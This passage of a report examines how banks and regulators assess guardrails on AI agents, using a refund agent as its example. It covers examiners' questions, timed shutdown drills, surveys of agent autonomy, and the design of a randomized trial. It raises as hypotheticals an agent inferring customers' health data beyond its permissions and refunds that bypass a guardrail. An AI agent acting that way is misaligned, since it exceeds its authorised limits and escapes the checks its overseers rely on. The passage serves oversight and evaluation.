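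In September 2026, the FCA published a review of how advanced AI may affect firms' cyber security. The review uses the term "harness engineering" for work on the environment, controls and processes around a model, which would include guardrails. It is closer to a survey than an inspection because it summarises what firms themselves reported (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It is therefore evidence of what firms believe about their controls, but it doesn't establish that the controls work.

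### What regulators ask banks

American regulators were asking banks about AI before the OCC gave examiners a framework in November. In June, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions during routine examinations (cited in PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In October, Reuters reported that three top American regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they used Chinese-developed technology (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

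The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of what evidence a bank could offer for its refund agent.

| What examiners ask | Evidence that would go beyond a written policy |
|---|---|
| Can the AI reach data beyond its authorised limits? | A test in which the agent tries to open other customers' records |
| Can it infer such data? | A review of what the agent writes about customers |
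| Can the bank shut it down? | A timed drill, including what happens to unfinished refunds |
| Do suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards? | The bank's own tests, and access to the suppliers' logs |
| What happens if the AI fails? | A day on which employees handle refunds without the agent |

An agent may be able to infer information that it isn't permitted to read. For example, a bank's refund agent may have permission to read a customer's payments but not her medical records. If she pays a cancer clinic every month, the agent can infer that she may be ill. A guardrail on data access would not detect this, because every lookup was permitted. The bank could reduce this risk by giving the agent only the disputed payment.

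A timed shutdown drill is much better evidence than a firm's statement that it can stop its agent. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds an hour and takes five minutes to stop after someone gives the order, it can issue about 83 more refunds. At the American bank's $200 limit, those could cost up to $16,600. An examiner could compare the result with the bank's own estimate of its losses.

Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Both central banks are concerned that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had feared. Recovery plans can limit the damage from a failure even if nobody can predict which agent will fail, but they do not make the failure less likely.

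Both Reuters reports rely on unnamed sources. They include regulators' questions but not the banks' answers, and the June report describes the questions as a way for regulators to learn how banks use AI. Examination findings are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether most banks could pass such tests. An examiner can also miss an agent that the bank doesn't know about, such as one a single department set up without telling anyone.

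### What surveys count

Surveys can include firms that have had no incidents or inspections. Albu reports the FCA's view that financial firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them. The Bank of England and FCA survey described at the start supports this, although only 2% of its 105 firms had agents with broad autonomy.

That 2% is only about two of the 105 firms. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The figure is also a poor measure of how much agents do unattended, and could easily be misread to mean that people approve nearly everything agents do. The refund agent, for example, would not count towards the 2% because it works within predefined rules, yet nobody approves its refunds below £200.

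In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This implies that about 58% of all the firms surveyed had agents with some autonomy. The two surveys give very different impressions but need not contradict each other, because "autonomy" and "broad autonomy" can mean different things. An agent that issues small refunds by itself could count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other.

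Neither set of figures shows whether firms have effective guardrails. The person who fills in a survey may not know about every agent, and has a reason to make the firm look well run. It is easy to answer yes to "Do you have appropriate controls over your agents?" It would be better to ask how many of the agents' actions moved money last month, and how many were blocked by a check outside the model. A firm that can't answer probably lacks either the guardrail or the log.

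*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers have made public about 30 prominent agents, rather than relying on firms' answers. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

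A low count suggests that a bank cannot choose an agent from public safety information alone, and should ask for test results before signing a contract. Developers may have tested their agents but kept the results private or shared them only with customers. Published results may also concern a product's default settings, whereas a bank adds its own tools and permissions. The index covers developers, so it leaves out guardrails that banks build themselves.

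### Comparing agents with and without guardrails

None of the evidence from these incidents, inspections and surveys compares firms that use guardrails with firms that don't. The LeanGuard tests made such a comparison, but with simulated customers.

A simple comparison of banks would be misleading even if they all published their figures. A bank that buys a guardrail may be more careful in other ways, which would make the guardrail look better than it is. But the bank may also let its agent make larger payments because it trusts the guardrail, which would have the opposite effect.

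One bank could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning cases. Half of its refund requests would go through the new guardrail and half through the existing controls, with a cap on total losses. If the bank considers this unfair to customers, it could compare two guardrails instead, or introduce one at different branches in a random order. It would need to measure at least the following:

| Measure | Where the figures would come from |
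|---|---|
| Wrong refunds, and the money lost | The payments system, and people who review a random sample of cases |
| Valid refunds refused or delayed | Complaints, and a random sample of refusals |
| Refunds that bypassed the guardrail | The payments system compared with the guardrail's log |
| Time until someone noticed a wrong refund | Dates in the payments system and incident reports |
| Employees' time | Records of approvals and corrections |

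The bank should not use the guardrail's own verdicts to decide which refunds were wrong, because then no refund the guardrail allowed could count as an error. The reviewers also should not know which group a case came from.

The study would have to be large because wrong refunds are probably rare. Let *p*₁ be the share of wrong refunds without the guardrail and *p*₂ the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

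*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. If the guardrail cut wrong refunds from 2% to 1%, about 2,350 cases in each group would be enough. If it cut them from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, each group would need about 470,000. At 1,000 refunds an hour, around the clock, the agent would take 39 days to handle both groups.

A busy bank could handle that many refunds, but its employees could not read 940,000 cases, and a random sample of 1,000 would be unlikely to contain even one wrong refund. A program could find every duplicate refund in the bank's payments system, so a study could cheaply measure whether the guardrail prevents duplicates. Measuring whether the guardrail stops refunds to customers who were not owed the money would be much more expensive, because someone would have to read each case.
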